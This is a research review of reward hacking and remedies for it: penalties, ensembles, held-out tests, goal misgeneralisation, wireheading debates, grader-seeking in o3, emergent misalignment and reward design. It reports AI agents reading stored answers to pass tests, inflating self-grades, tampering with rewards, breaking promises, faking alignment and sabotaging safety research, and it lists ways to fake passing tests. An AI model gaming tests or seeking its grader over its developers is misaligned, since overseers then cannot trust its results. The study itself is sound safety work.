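*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single explanation for such failures, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. People judge an answer by many qualities, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, but an evaluator compresses these into a score, so very different answers can score the same. For example, a checker that is given only the final result may treat a valid proof and a fabricated one alike. Optimisation then makes whichever is easier to produce more common. If developers repair the evaluator and train again, the model and evaluator adapt to each other, and Wang and colleagues argue that this often preserves shared blind spots.

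Compression alone does not cause the problem, because, as Wahi points out, a single number can rank all the answers to a particular task correctly. Loss of information also doesn't explain every case here, since the empty rubric won through a badly chosen default value. The hypothesis is most useful for deciding where to intervene, because a designer can make the evaluator record more, optimise less, or change how the evaluator and the optimiser adapt to each other. Unlike the curves of Gao and colleagues, it doesn't predict when a particular score will start to mislead.

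### Penalties for moving too far

The most common remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to the trained model's KL divergence from the original model. This assumes that the evaluator is reliable near the original model's behaviour. In the 2022 experiments, the penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. For a given divergence, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score. Gao and colleagues suspected that other training settings might change this result.

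The mathematical guarantee behind the penalty is weak. Wahi shows that if the evaluator's error always lies within a range of width W, optimisation can widen the average gap between proxy and true reward by at most W√(KL/2). With both rewards between 0 and 1, W is at most 2. A KL divergence of 0.02 limits the extra gap to 0.2. For best-of-4, where the KL divergence is at most 0.64, the limit is 1.13, which is more than the true reward's whole range.

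If the proxy's error has no limit, even a tiny divergence can allow over-optimisation. Suppose an output has a probability of one in a million and a proxy score of a million. Raising its probability to one in a thousand adds about 1,000 to the average proxy score, with a KL divergence of only 0.006. This is why Kwa and colleagues concluded that a KL penalty doesn't protect against heavy-tailed errors.

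The chi-squared divergence reacts much more strongly to such a change. It is the average squared ratio of new to old probability, taken over the old policy, minus 1. For the same shift it is about 1. Laidlaw and colleagues, who defined reward hacking relative to a base policy, use it to penalise changes in an agent's visit counts. Liu and colleagues, in their work on correlated proxies, went further and trained a policy for the worst true reward that still has a given correlation, r, with the proxy. With P as the policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, they proved that

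gain in true reward ≥ rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

Both gains are measured in standard deviations of the reward under the base policy. Suppose r is 0.6 and P is 1. If χ² is 1.25, the true reward must rise by at least 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. If χ² is 2, the lower bound is −0.2, so the new policy could be worse than the base policy.

Across five test environments, including traffic control and a language-model task, this method had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw's and stayed competitive on the true reward. The first result is less impressive because the method trains for exactly that worst case. The guarantee also requires a correct value for r and covers only policies that stay within situations the base policy visits. Liu and colleagues could not determine the best r directly, so for each task they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values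 of r ranged from 0.3 to 0.9.

### Several evaluators and their disagreements

Averaging several reward models reduces the errors that they don't share. In the first example, averaging five models with independent errors would cut the error variance to a fifth, and the best of 100 candidates would have an average true value of 2.29 instead of 1.77. That average would be 1.98 if the models shared half of their error variance, and it would stay at 1.77 if they shared all of it.

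Thomas Coste and colleagues reported in 2024 that cautious use of an ensemble of reward models almost eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling, in a set-up with a gold model like Gao's. *Helping or Herding?*, by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because their members made similar errors. In Liu and colleagues' language-model task, an ensemble improved only slightly on the original policy's true reward and did worse than their robust method in the worst case.

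Disagreement among models can also serve as a warning. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) divides an action's estimated value by 1 plus a weighted uncertainty term, which combines disagreement among value estimates with disagreement among annotators. An action worth 8 with an uncertainty of 3 then scores 2, and loses to an action worth 5 with an uncertainty of 0.5, which scores 3.33. The formula is only safe for positive values, because dividing a negative value moves it closer to zero. An action worth −6 with an uncertainty of 2 scores −2, and so ranks above an action with a certain value of −3.

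In a 10 by 10 grid with three deceptive traps, the method cut trap visits from 4,289.5 to 274 over the last 100 episodes. Another table in the paper gives 141 and 10 visits for a grid of the same size. Average reward fell from 165.87 to 1.23, which Singha describes as intended because the traps gave points. But at the standard 4 points a visit, the 274 remaining visits alone would have earned about 11 points per episode, so the agent seems rarely to have reached the real goal, worth 10. The agent avoided traps, but this result doesn't show that it learned the task.

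The method assumes the reward is most wrong where the estimates disagree most, so it would not discount the reward where they all make the same mistake.

### Fresh judgments and protected tests

A designer can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes, to train the evaluator on the outputs it now has to judge. Gao and colleagues calculated, but did not test, that splitting training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add βd log k to the gold score. With β at 0.2, d at 5 and four rounds, the gain would be about 1.4. The calculation assumes that every new model is as good as the first and that the distances covered in each round add up. Retraining also would not reduce the ordinary noise in each model.

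A held-out evaluator checks the result of training but takes no part in it. The gold model played this role in 2022, and a developer could have used its scores to decide when to stop. The kind of independence needed depends on the failure being checked for. New test cases scored by the same judge can expose memorised answers, but not a trick that works on that judge everywhere. A second judge may expose the trick, but it can miss memorisation if it scores only the old cases.

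In Wahi's largest contract suite, the optimiser worked on 81 cases and never saw the other 19. The pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases and 10.5 on the 19. These similar gains are good evidence against memorisation, although 10.5 points is only two cases out of 19. Most of the other suites were too small for a useful held-out group.

One defective case also helped expose cheating. Its stored answer was wrong, so no honest agent could pass it. When agents scored 100% on the 47-case suite that contained it, the score led to the discovery that they had been reading saved answers from disk. Agents with the same instructions scored 68.1% once they could no longer access the files. Wahi now plants such cases deliberately, but an agent that exploits only some of the answers could still avoid them.

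A held-out test loses its value if developers keep choosing whichever version scores best on it. Each choice uses a little information about the test, so after enough rounds the score becomes another proxy being optimised. Developers can avoid this by keeping a final set of cases that nobody consults until the end, but they can use that set properly only once.

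## When the trained agent pursues something other than the reward

An agent can learn the wrong goal even after a designer has fully repaired the evaluator. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that earned a correct reward throughout training but, in a new situation, competently pursued something else and scored badly on that reward. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation. It differs from reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a faulty reward.

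Suppose a cleaning robot trains only in flats where dust gathers under the window, and its owner then moves it to a flat where dust gathers by the door. If the robot crashes into the furniture, its skills have failed to carry over. If it steers around the furniture but vacuums the clean floor under the window, it has kept its skills and is pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues consider the second failure more dangerous, because a capable agent can do much more in pursuit of a wrong goal.

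The definition involves two rewards, the intended reward R and some other reward R′. A policy π misgeneralises if

in training: π is close to the best policy for both R and R′

in new situations: π is close to the best policy for R′ but not for R

During training, the two rewards favour the same behaviour, so the designer cannot tell from the agent's score which one the agent has learned to pursue.

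### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the problem in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. The researchers used a policy-gradient method to train agents on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When they then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

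*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. This is weak evidence that the agent was pursuing the coin, because the coin often lies on its route. A simple program that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent may have gained the other 3.6 percentage points just by avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

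Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agent missed the visible coin slightly less often, so the coin may have influenced it a little.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it, and more random placement helped further. An agent that ignored the coin would still hit it by chance in perhaps half of those levels, so it would lose only about 1% of the available reward. That was apparently enough to favour the right goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later found them throughout the level.

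Other tasks needed more variety in training. In a maze, a simulated mouse trained with cheese in the top right-hand corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained mice with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner. The mice kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

It can also be hard to tell which wrong goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent had a policy and a separate network that estimated the value of each state. Those estimates were highest at the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them, so the agent seemed to be trying to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. The two networks had learned different substitutes for the coin,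 even though they trained on the same rewards.

After training to reach a yellow line in another maze, the agent had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. The agent had no way to tell from the training mazes whether colour or shape mattered, though a designer who wanted lines would call the choice a mistake.

Another task rewarded the agent only for opening chests, and opening each one used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up a goal like this when it is easier to learn than the intended one or brings results more often along the way.

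### The argument that agents will seize the signal

The agent might also learn to pursue the reward itself, since the reward accompanies the intended result in every successful training run. Such an agent would have a reason to interfere with whatever produces the reward. Researchers call such interference wireheading or reward tampering. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau (2011) and Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne (2022) argued that a capable enough learner would seek control of the reward signal.

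Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, give a compact version of the argument. It has four premises:

1. The agent chooses the actions that bring the highest expected return, and each reward lies between 0 and 1.
2. Some tampering action sets the reward to 1.
3. Honest work earns at most r on average, where r is less than 1.
4. The tampering action is always available.

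An agent that tampers at every step has a return of 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). If it works for one step and tampers afterwards, its return is at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is 1 − r, which is always positive. If r is 0.8 and γ is 0.9, tampering throughout gives a return of 10, and working for one step first reduces it to 9.8. The same calculation applies at every step, so the agent never works.

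*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds that an agent could protect a corrupted reward from repair. In its example, an agent is supposed to learn whether its user wants rocks or diamonds, but it discovers that it can earn more by rewriting its own reward function and avoiding correction. Africa and Ting point out that the designer would have to keep the agent from influencing the measurement of the user's wishes. Making that measurement more accurate would not solve the problem.

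The arithmetic is correct, so the dispute is about the premises. The most important premise is that the agent chooses its actions to get the reward. The argument also requires that the agent has discovered the tampering action or can predict its effects.

### The argument that reward only reinforces

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay about policy-gradient training, Alex Turner rejects the premise that trained agents choose actions for the sake of reward. He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot earns a point for binning rubbish, the update strengthens the computations it used to recognise the rubbish, drive towards it and pick it up. The update strengthens a thought about reward only if that thought helped to produce the action. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing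 the task to completing the task without getting the reward.

The policy-gradient formula supports part of this, because each update depends on actions that the agent actually took. Suppose a robot has a one in a million chance per run of pressing its own reward button. After 10,000 runs, there is a 99% chance that it has never pressed the button, in which case training has never reinforced pressing it. Some algorithms are proven to find the best policy, but only under conditions such as trying every action often enough, and Turner argues that no real agent explores that thoroughly. He adds that an intelligent agent that already cares about tidy rooms would avoid the button, because it would foresee that pressing it would change what it cares about.

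An agent might still press the button by accident early in training, and the reward would then make the agent more likely to press it again. Turner proposes keeping the button out of reach until the agent can predict the effect of pressing it.

His argument also applies less well to agents that plan. If the forward model in PETS predicted that pressing a button would bring the highest reward, the planner would choose to press it even if the agent had never done so before. Turner accepts this for AIXI, an idealised agent defined to maximise reward, but considers AIXI irrelevant to real systems. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagrees about how common such cases are and holds that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms treat reward as the target.

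Turner has since withdrawn his argument that an agent must form its main goals before it knows anything about reward. A language model reads about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before its reward training begins. In *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he concedes that thoughts about reward could therefore be present from the start and training could strengthen them. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously.

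### Rats and models with access to the signal

The word "wireheading" comes from an experiment on rats. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that electrically stimulating certain brain regions, including the septal area, worked as a reward. Africa and Ting describe rats that stimulated themselves compulsively instead of pursuing natural rewards such as food.

The rat experiments show how strongly direct access to a reward signal can affect behaviour, but they don't settle the dispute, because the stimulation followed the animal's own action and both accounts predict more of that action. A better test would be whether an agent that had never experienced the signal would work to gain access to it. The behaviour also doesn't prove that the rats enjoyed the stimulation, since Berridge's work suggests that an animal can be strongly drawn to something without liking it more.

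People are harder to interpret because they can foresee the effects of a drug. Turner thinks most people avoid addictive drugs because they care about other things. A reader of his later essay replied that drugs may be a poor way to get reward over a lifetime, and that many people would wirehead if they could do it reliably.

Africa and Ting used REINFORCE to train two small language models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, for 500 rounds. The models worked on arithmetic, film reviews and one-sentence news summaries, and graded themselves after each answer. In one condition, that grade was the reward, so the model directly controlled its reward. In another, the reward came from an outside measure of accuracy.

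On the summaries, the 8-billion-parameter model that set its own reward soon averaged a reward of about 0.95, while its measured accuracy was about 0.05. A version with an outside evaluator and no self-grading reached about 0.20 on both. When the model graded itself but the grades didn't affect its reward, they were still about 0.55 too high on average, compared with 0.92 when they did, so much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. The smaller model also inflated its grades in arithmetic but still answered 75% of the problems correctly, which shows that an agent can do some of the work and also manipulate the measurement.

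These models produced a grade in every round, so training could reward high grades from the beginning, without the models first having to find the signal. The experiment confirms that reinforcement will train an agent to exploit a signal it can already influence, which Turner doesn't deny.

Tampering was much rarer when it took more effort. By Turner's account, the models that Denison and colleagues had trained on easier loopholes modified their own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He sees this as support for his view, since the models rarely took an obvious opportunity to tamper. But further training could reinforce the tampering that did occur.

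Turner distinguishes tampering from what he calls specification gaming, the much more common practice of writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. He argues that the frequency of specification gaming is weak evidence of whether a model pursues reward for its own sake. The boundary between the two is not always clear. Some readers of his later essay disagreed about a model that replaced the timer used to measure its program's speed. One considered this an attack on the reward calculation, while another thought the timer was only an input to the calculation, like a camera.

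### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

A model that seeks its grader's approval behaves just like one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what they want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained the model further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that described the grader's preferences, because stating those preferences in the prompt might have revealed that this was a test.

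Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of each model on different documents. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred double quotation marks in code and a developer that preferred single ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy then used double quotation marks in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the 50-percentage-point difference would measure how far the model followed the grader's preference over the developer's. To check the method, they applied it to three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. It identified all three correctly on short Python tasks, but on three other sets of tasks it showed the model trained to please users slightly favouring the grader.

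They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a capability-only training run with no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish the job only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
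|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late version's honesty therefore depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted, even when that conflicted with its developer's wishes. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the preference for the grader over other authorities grew during training, while preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed much less. This makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

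The documents may have had other effects, since both sets made the early version break fewer promises, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often. Grader preference also grew less, and less consistently, on some of the coding tasks. These were unreleased versions, so the percentages don't apply to the o3 that people used.

The results are still the best evidence so far that reward training can make a model care about its grader. They don't establish that o3 was a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. When the late version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it mostly gave up the task rather than break its promise, which comes close to meeting his definition. But people value a kept promise for its own sake, and none of these tests offered the model a reward for doing something with no other merit, such as tampering with a score. Højmark and colleagues also leave open whether a model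 seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further modification.

They cite related evidence from inside another model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic found that the model's unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training, and that suppressing its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. Reasoning about the grader had apparently helped the model earn reward, and on Turner's own account, reward strengthens the computations that help earn it.

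### The analogy with evolution

Both sides also appeal to human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies, yet people use contraception and eat sweets that harm their health. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* explains how this could happen. An animal can't work out that eating fat in autumn will help it survive the winter and breed in summer. Evolution produced brains that treat the taste of fat as a reward, which comes soon enough for the animal to learn from it. When humans later became able to plan, they planned how to get the things their brains already treated as rewards. The simulations by Singh and colleagues, in which the best reward function differed from fitness, fit this explanation.

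Turner uses the analogy with evolution to argue against the common inference that, because training selects agents for high reward, it must produce agents that pursue reward. Evolution selected for reproduction without producing creatures that mainly pursue it, and this one counterexample is enough to show that the inference isn't valid in general. Predicting what an artificial agent will pursue requires a closer match between evolution and training, and the analogy has several weaknesses there.

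Early humans could not have aimed at genetic fitness, because nobody had the concept. Yudkowsky notes that people first understood natural selection less than two centuries ago. A language model has the concept of reward before its reward training begins, so it doesn't face this obstacle.

Another is that evolution and a brain's learning work on different levels. Evolution shaped the brain's reward system, and each brain learns from that system during its lifetime. That learning is arguably closer to a policy gradient than natural selection is. If so, the relevant question is whether people pursue their brain's rewards, and they often do. A reader of Turner's essay gave the example of obesity, which has spread as manufacturers have made food more rewarding to eat.

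Designers can also intervene in ways that evolution could not. Langosco and colleagues only had to move the coin in a few levels, whereas natural selection could not add contraceptives to the ancestral environment and favor those of our ancestors who still had children. Yudkowsky allows that another billion years of selection might produce creatures that pursue reproduction directly, so the present mismatch may partly reflect how slowly species adapt to new conditions.

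### From cheating on tests to sabotage

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests may also learn broader lessons about how to behave. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about known ways to cheat. They then used rewards to train it on coding environments from Anthropic's own training where those cheats were possible.

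*The Cheating Machine* (Bordoloi, 2025) lists three ways a model could pass tests without solving the task. It could return an object that counts as equal to anything, so that every comparison with the right answer succeeds. It could end the program early with the code that signals success. Or it could alter the testing software so that failed tests appear to pass.

The model learned to cheat on tests, and it also behaved worse in situations unrelated to them. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with hypothetical hackers, reasoned about harmful goals and tried to sabotage research meant to detect such behaviour. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. The researchers had taught the model about the cheats in advance, so the study shows that this can happen but not how often it happens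 in normal training.

Højmark and colleagues measured a milder kind of spread. Two open models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat also became more responsive to a grader on tasks where there was nothing to cheat at. In a harmless choice between two styles of Python, the training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

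In a more serious example, Anthropic tested a model that had been rewarded for exploiting known loopholes. Financiarul reports that during a cybersecurity exercise, the model attacked systems outside its assignment to get the correct answers. The report includes no rates, so it gives little idea of how large the effect is.

A plausible explanation is that when a model has learned that its developers don't want it to special-case the tests, each reward for doing so also strengthens its tendency to disregard what they want. That tendency can affect its behaviour even in tasks without tests.

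### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

If this explanation is right, the same cheat should do less damage when the model has permission. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied this idea in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained models on flawed examples with prompts that explicitly asked for the flaw. For code that special-cases the tests, the prompt asks for a program that works on the given tests and fails on other inputs. The developer leaves the request out when people use the model. In four settings, the models learned less of the unwanted behaviour, without much loss of the skills the examples were meant to teach.

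Wichers and colleagues also found that a prompt works better if it strongly produces the unwanted behaviour before training. The policy-gradient calculation may explain why. Suppose a model special-cases the tests 5% of the time under a normal prompt and 90% of the time when asked to. If a single weight controls the choice, training on one example of special-casing changes that weight in proportion to 1 minus the current probability. The change is therefore proportional to 0.95 under the normal prompt but only 0.10 with the request.

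Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, reports that a single system prompt limited the unwanted side effects of flawed training data. Part of the benefit may come from using any fixed prompt during training, whether or not it permits the behaviour, because the model may come to associate the behaviour with that prompt. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work by Riché and Warncke that gives this explanation.

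MacDiarmid and colleagues tried the method in reward training. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), telling the model that the cheats were acceptable removed the wider misconduct, although the model still learned to cheat. The method therefore did more to protect the model's general conduct than the quality of its code. Anthropic has since used it in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

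A later paper, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, reports that the method gives only partial protection against reward hacking during reinforcement learning. One difficulty is that the model generates its own training examples, so permitting it to cheat can make it cheat more, and the reward then reinforces the cheating. A variant called recontextualization avoids this by generating answers under a prompt that discourages cheating, then training the model on them under a prompt that permits it.

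The misconduct can also remain hidden. *Inoculation Adapters* describes 2026 experiments in which models seemed to have recovered after inoculation prompting, further training on harmless data, or training on a mixture of good and bad examples. Certain cues still brought the bad behaviour back. In inoculated models, a prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt could trigger it, even if the new prompt was harmless or asked for the opposite. An instruction not to special-case the tests might therefore lead a model to special-case them.

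## Conditions under which the intended behaviour was learned

Studies that compare several rewards on the same task and judge them by a separate measure provide better evidence than collected cases of reward hacking. A designer can't learn from those cases how often rewards work.

### Rewards that people write

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people with a background in reinforcement learning an hour to train an agent to feed itself in a small grid. Seventeen of the participants were doctoral students. Food lies in one corner of the grid and water in another, and walls block some moves. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The agent's true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. Participants chose the learning algorithm, its settings and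 four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

A reward of one point for each step without hunger would have been correct, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Almost all participants (97%) added rewards or penalties for other things. Of the 30 final rewards, 25 still made the intended behaviour optimal when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners.

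One participant settled on these values:

| State of the agent | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

These values are mostly reasonable as ratings of how good each state is, but they can reward an agent more for staying at the water than for going to eat. Suppose that the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in this participant's grid, and that the agent never gets thirsty on the way to the food but always does after ten steps of eating. A round trip then earns about 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. An agent that keeps drinking at the water and never eats earns 0.3 per step.

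Booth and colleagues think this way of rating states was the main cause of the faulty rewards. 83% of participants considered how good each state was, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. The people who trained TAMER agents by pressing keys made the same mistake, so expertise doesn't seem to prevent it.

Trial and error can also fit a reward too closely to one learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards, ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores during training, and repeated this with other settings. They compared the rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Changing the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a correlation of 0.07, so a reward that beat another at the first setting had only about a 54% chance of beating it at the second. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation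 of 0.11. For 107 rewards that participants wrote, the correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

Each ranking is based on ten training runs per reward, so noise probably lowers these correlations somewhat. In the most extreme case, one reward led to 232,055 steps without hunger under one algorithm and 107 under another, out of a possible million. When Booth and colleagues ran it 30 more times, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap shrank by almost half but was still very large.

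Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One of them discarded a reward that scored 138,092 and kept one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. The test may exaggerate the problem, because a discarded reward had to beat the final one with only one of the three algorithms. It also covers only one simple task, but if experts make these mistakes in a grid of 16 or 36 squares, there is little reason to expect them to do better in a harder task. In a separate survey, 92% of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

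Booth and colleagues recommend writing two versions of the reward. The first defines the task and stays fixed so that it can be used to measure success. The second helps the agent learn, and the designer can tune it like any other setting.

### Checking a reward before training

Some faults in a reward function can be found without training an agent. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose eight checks and apply them to rewards from 19 papers on self-driving cars. The simplest check computes the returns for two outcomes that everyone would rank the same way, to see whether the better outcome gets the higher return. For example, a car that stays parked should get a higher return than one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Nine of the ten papers they examined most closely gave enough detail for this check, and seven of the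 nine rewards gave the crash the higher return.

One of the seven comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Its reward adds up

- 1 point for each metre of progress;
- 0.05 points for each km/h of added speed;
- −0.00002 points for a total wreck, and proportionally less for lighter damage;
- −2 points for moving fully onto the pavement, and another −2 for moving fully into the wrong lane.

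Suppose the route is 1 km long and the car reaches 60 km/h, then swerves into the wrong lane and wrecks itself at the halfway point. Its return is

500 + 0.05 × 60 − 0.00002 − 2 ≈ 501

The parked car gets 0. Under this reward, wrecking the car costs as much as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress.

A completed trip would earn 1,003, so a perfect driver would still have no reason to crash. The fault matters for an agent that can't yet drive reliably, because the reward tells it to set off anyway. A second check measures how much risk a reward accepts. One of the two rewards that passed the first check was for crossing an intersection, and Knox and colleagues estimate these returns:

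| Outcome | Return |
|---|---|
| Crosses successfully | 0.8 |
| Stays where it is until time runs out | −1 |
| Crashes halfway | −10.1 |

A successful crossing is worth 1.8 more than staying put, and a crash is worth 9.1 less, so about five successful crossings make up for one crash. The crossing is about 20 metres long, so driving earns more reward than waiting if the car goes more than about 110 metres between crashes. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than Knox and colleagues estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, although one of them was for a racing game.

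The intersection reward would need a collision penalty of about 90,000 instead of 10 to require 1,000 km between crashes. An untrained agent with that penalty would probably learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that can already drive, or with a small penalty that is raised to its true value as the agent improves.

They also judged that 13 of the 19 papers rewarded particular ways of driving, such as staying in the centre of the lane, as well as good outcomes. They studied eight of these 13 closely, and none kept the rewards for ways of driving separate from the true reward or offered a guarantee like the one for potential-based bonuses. The checks cover the rewards as written, so they don't show how the trained cars drove, and their results depend on assumptions such as the length of the route.

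*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) compares outcomes to measure how well the preferences implied by a reward match a person's. It warns that the measure can mislead if people's stated preferences differ from their actual ones.

### Letting a language model write the reward

A program can carry out the trial and error itself. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 write rewards for 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, including four-legged walkers and five-fingered hands. The search for each task goes like this:

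1. GPT-4 gets a description of the task and the simulator code that defines the robot's states and actions. It writes 16 reward functions.
2. A policy-gradient method trains a policy on each reward function that runs without errors.
3. A task score, F, rates each policy. The people who built the task wrote this score, which for the two-handed tasks is simply 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. GPT-4 then gets the best reward function, along with a record of how F and each part of the reward changed during training. It writes 16 new versions.
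5. After five rounds, the program keeps the reward function with the highest F.

Ma and colleagues ran this search five times per task, which makes up to 400 reward functions.

The record in step 4 matters because F alone isn't enough to identify which part of a reward is at fault. Without the record, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%. In one example, a robot hand has to turn an object. The first version of the reward added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, so the hand got more reward for staying away. The revised version uses e^(−10 × distance), which increases as the fingertip gets closer.

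The same example also gained a penalty for turning the object too fast, but above the speed limit of 0.5, the printed formula penalises faster turning less. The penalty is 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 but only 0.001 at 1.5. A search that evaluates reward functions by F can keep a senseless term as long as the policy still scores well.

Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. In their more detailed results, Eureka's rewards matched or beat the experts' on all nine tasks in one group and 15 of 20 in the other. This is 24 of 29 tasks, or 83%, so the reported figure seems to include ties.

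The comparison is fairly careful. The benchmark's developers had tuned the training settings for the human rewards, and Ma and colleagues trained five new policies on each final reward so that the result did not depend on one lucky run. Evolution also helped, as two rounds of 16 reward functions did better than 32 first attempts. In the mathematical searches of Gideoni and colleagues, by contrast, simple sampling often did as well as evolution. But the final rewards may suit only the one training algorithm used in the search, a kind of overfitting that Booth and colleagues found.

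A bigger limitation is that F both chose the winning reward and decided whether it had beaten the human one. If F leaves something out, the search can exploit the gap and the result will still count as a success. Ma and colleagues tested this with a simulated humanoid that had to run. They made a second version of its reward, replacing the automatic record with a person's written comments on how it moved. Twenty people who had not seen the robots before compared short videos of the two agents. A large majority preferred the agent trained with the comments, which ran slightly slower but more steadily and safely, an improvement that F did not capture.

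Later systems try to reduce the computation the search needs or remove its dependence on F. *EvoNav* (2026) designs rewards for robot navigation. It discards weak candidates with simple rules before any training, improves the rest with quick tests on a lightweight model, and trains complete policies only for the most promising ones. *R^2E* (2026) divides the work among three roles, the Explorer, the Guardian and the Evolver, and moves gradually from a broad search to refining good candidates.

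LEARN-Opt, the system in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), creates its own measure of success instead of using a task score written by a person. This makes it usable where no such score exists, but the human-written score was the only part of Eureka that didn't come from the model. In LEARN-Opt, a misinterpretation of the task may introduce the same mistake into both the reward and the measure of success, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the agent does what the designer wants.

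### Rewards that a rule can check

In mathematics and programming, a simple program can often supply a trusted score. The Chinese company DeepSeek used rules to reward answers to reasoning problems when it trained DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model it released in 2025. A program compared the final answer with the known correct answer, or compiled the code and ran it on test cases, and another rule checked the answer's format. The developers did not use a learned reward model for these problems because they had found that large-scale training with one can lead to reward hacking. Retraining the reward model would also have taken more computing and complicated the process. They still used learned reward models for general requests, where no rule can identify a good answer.

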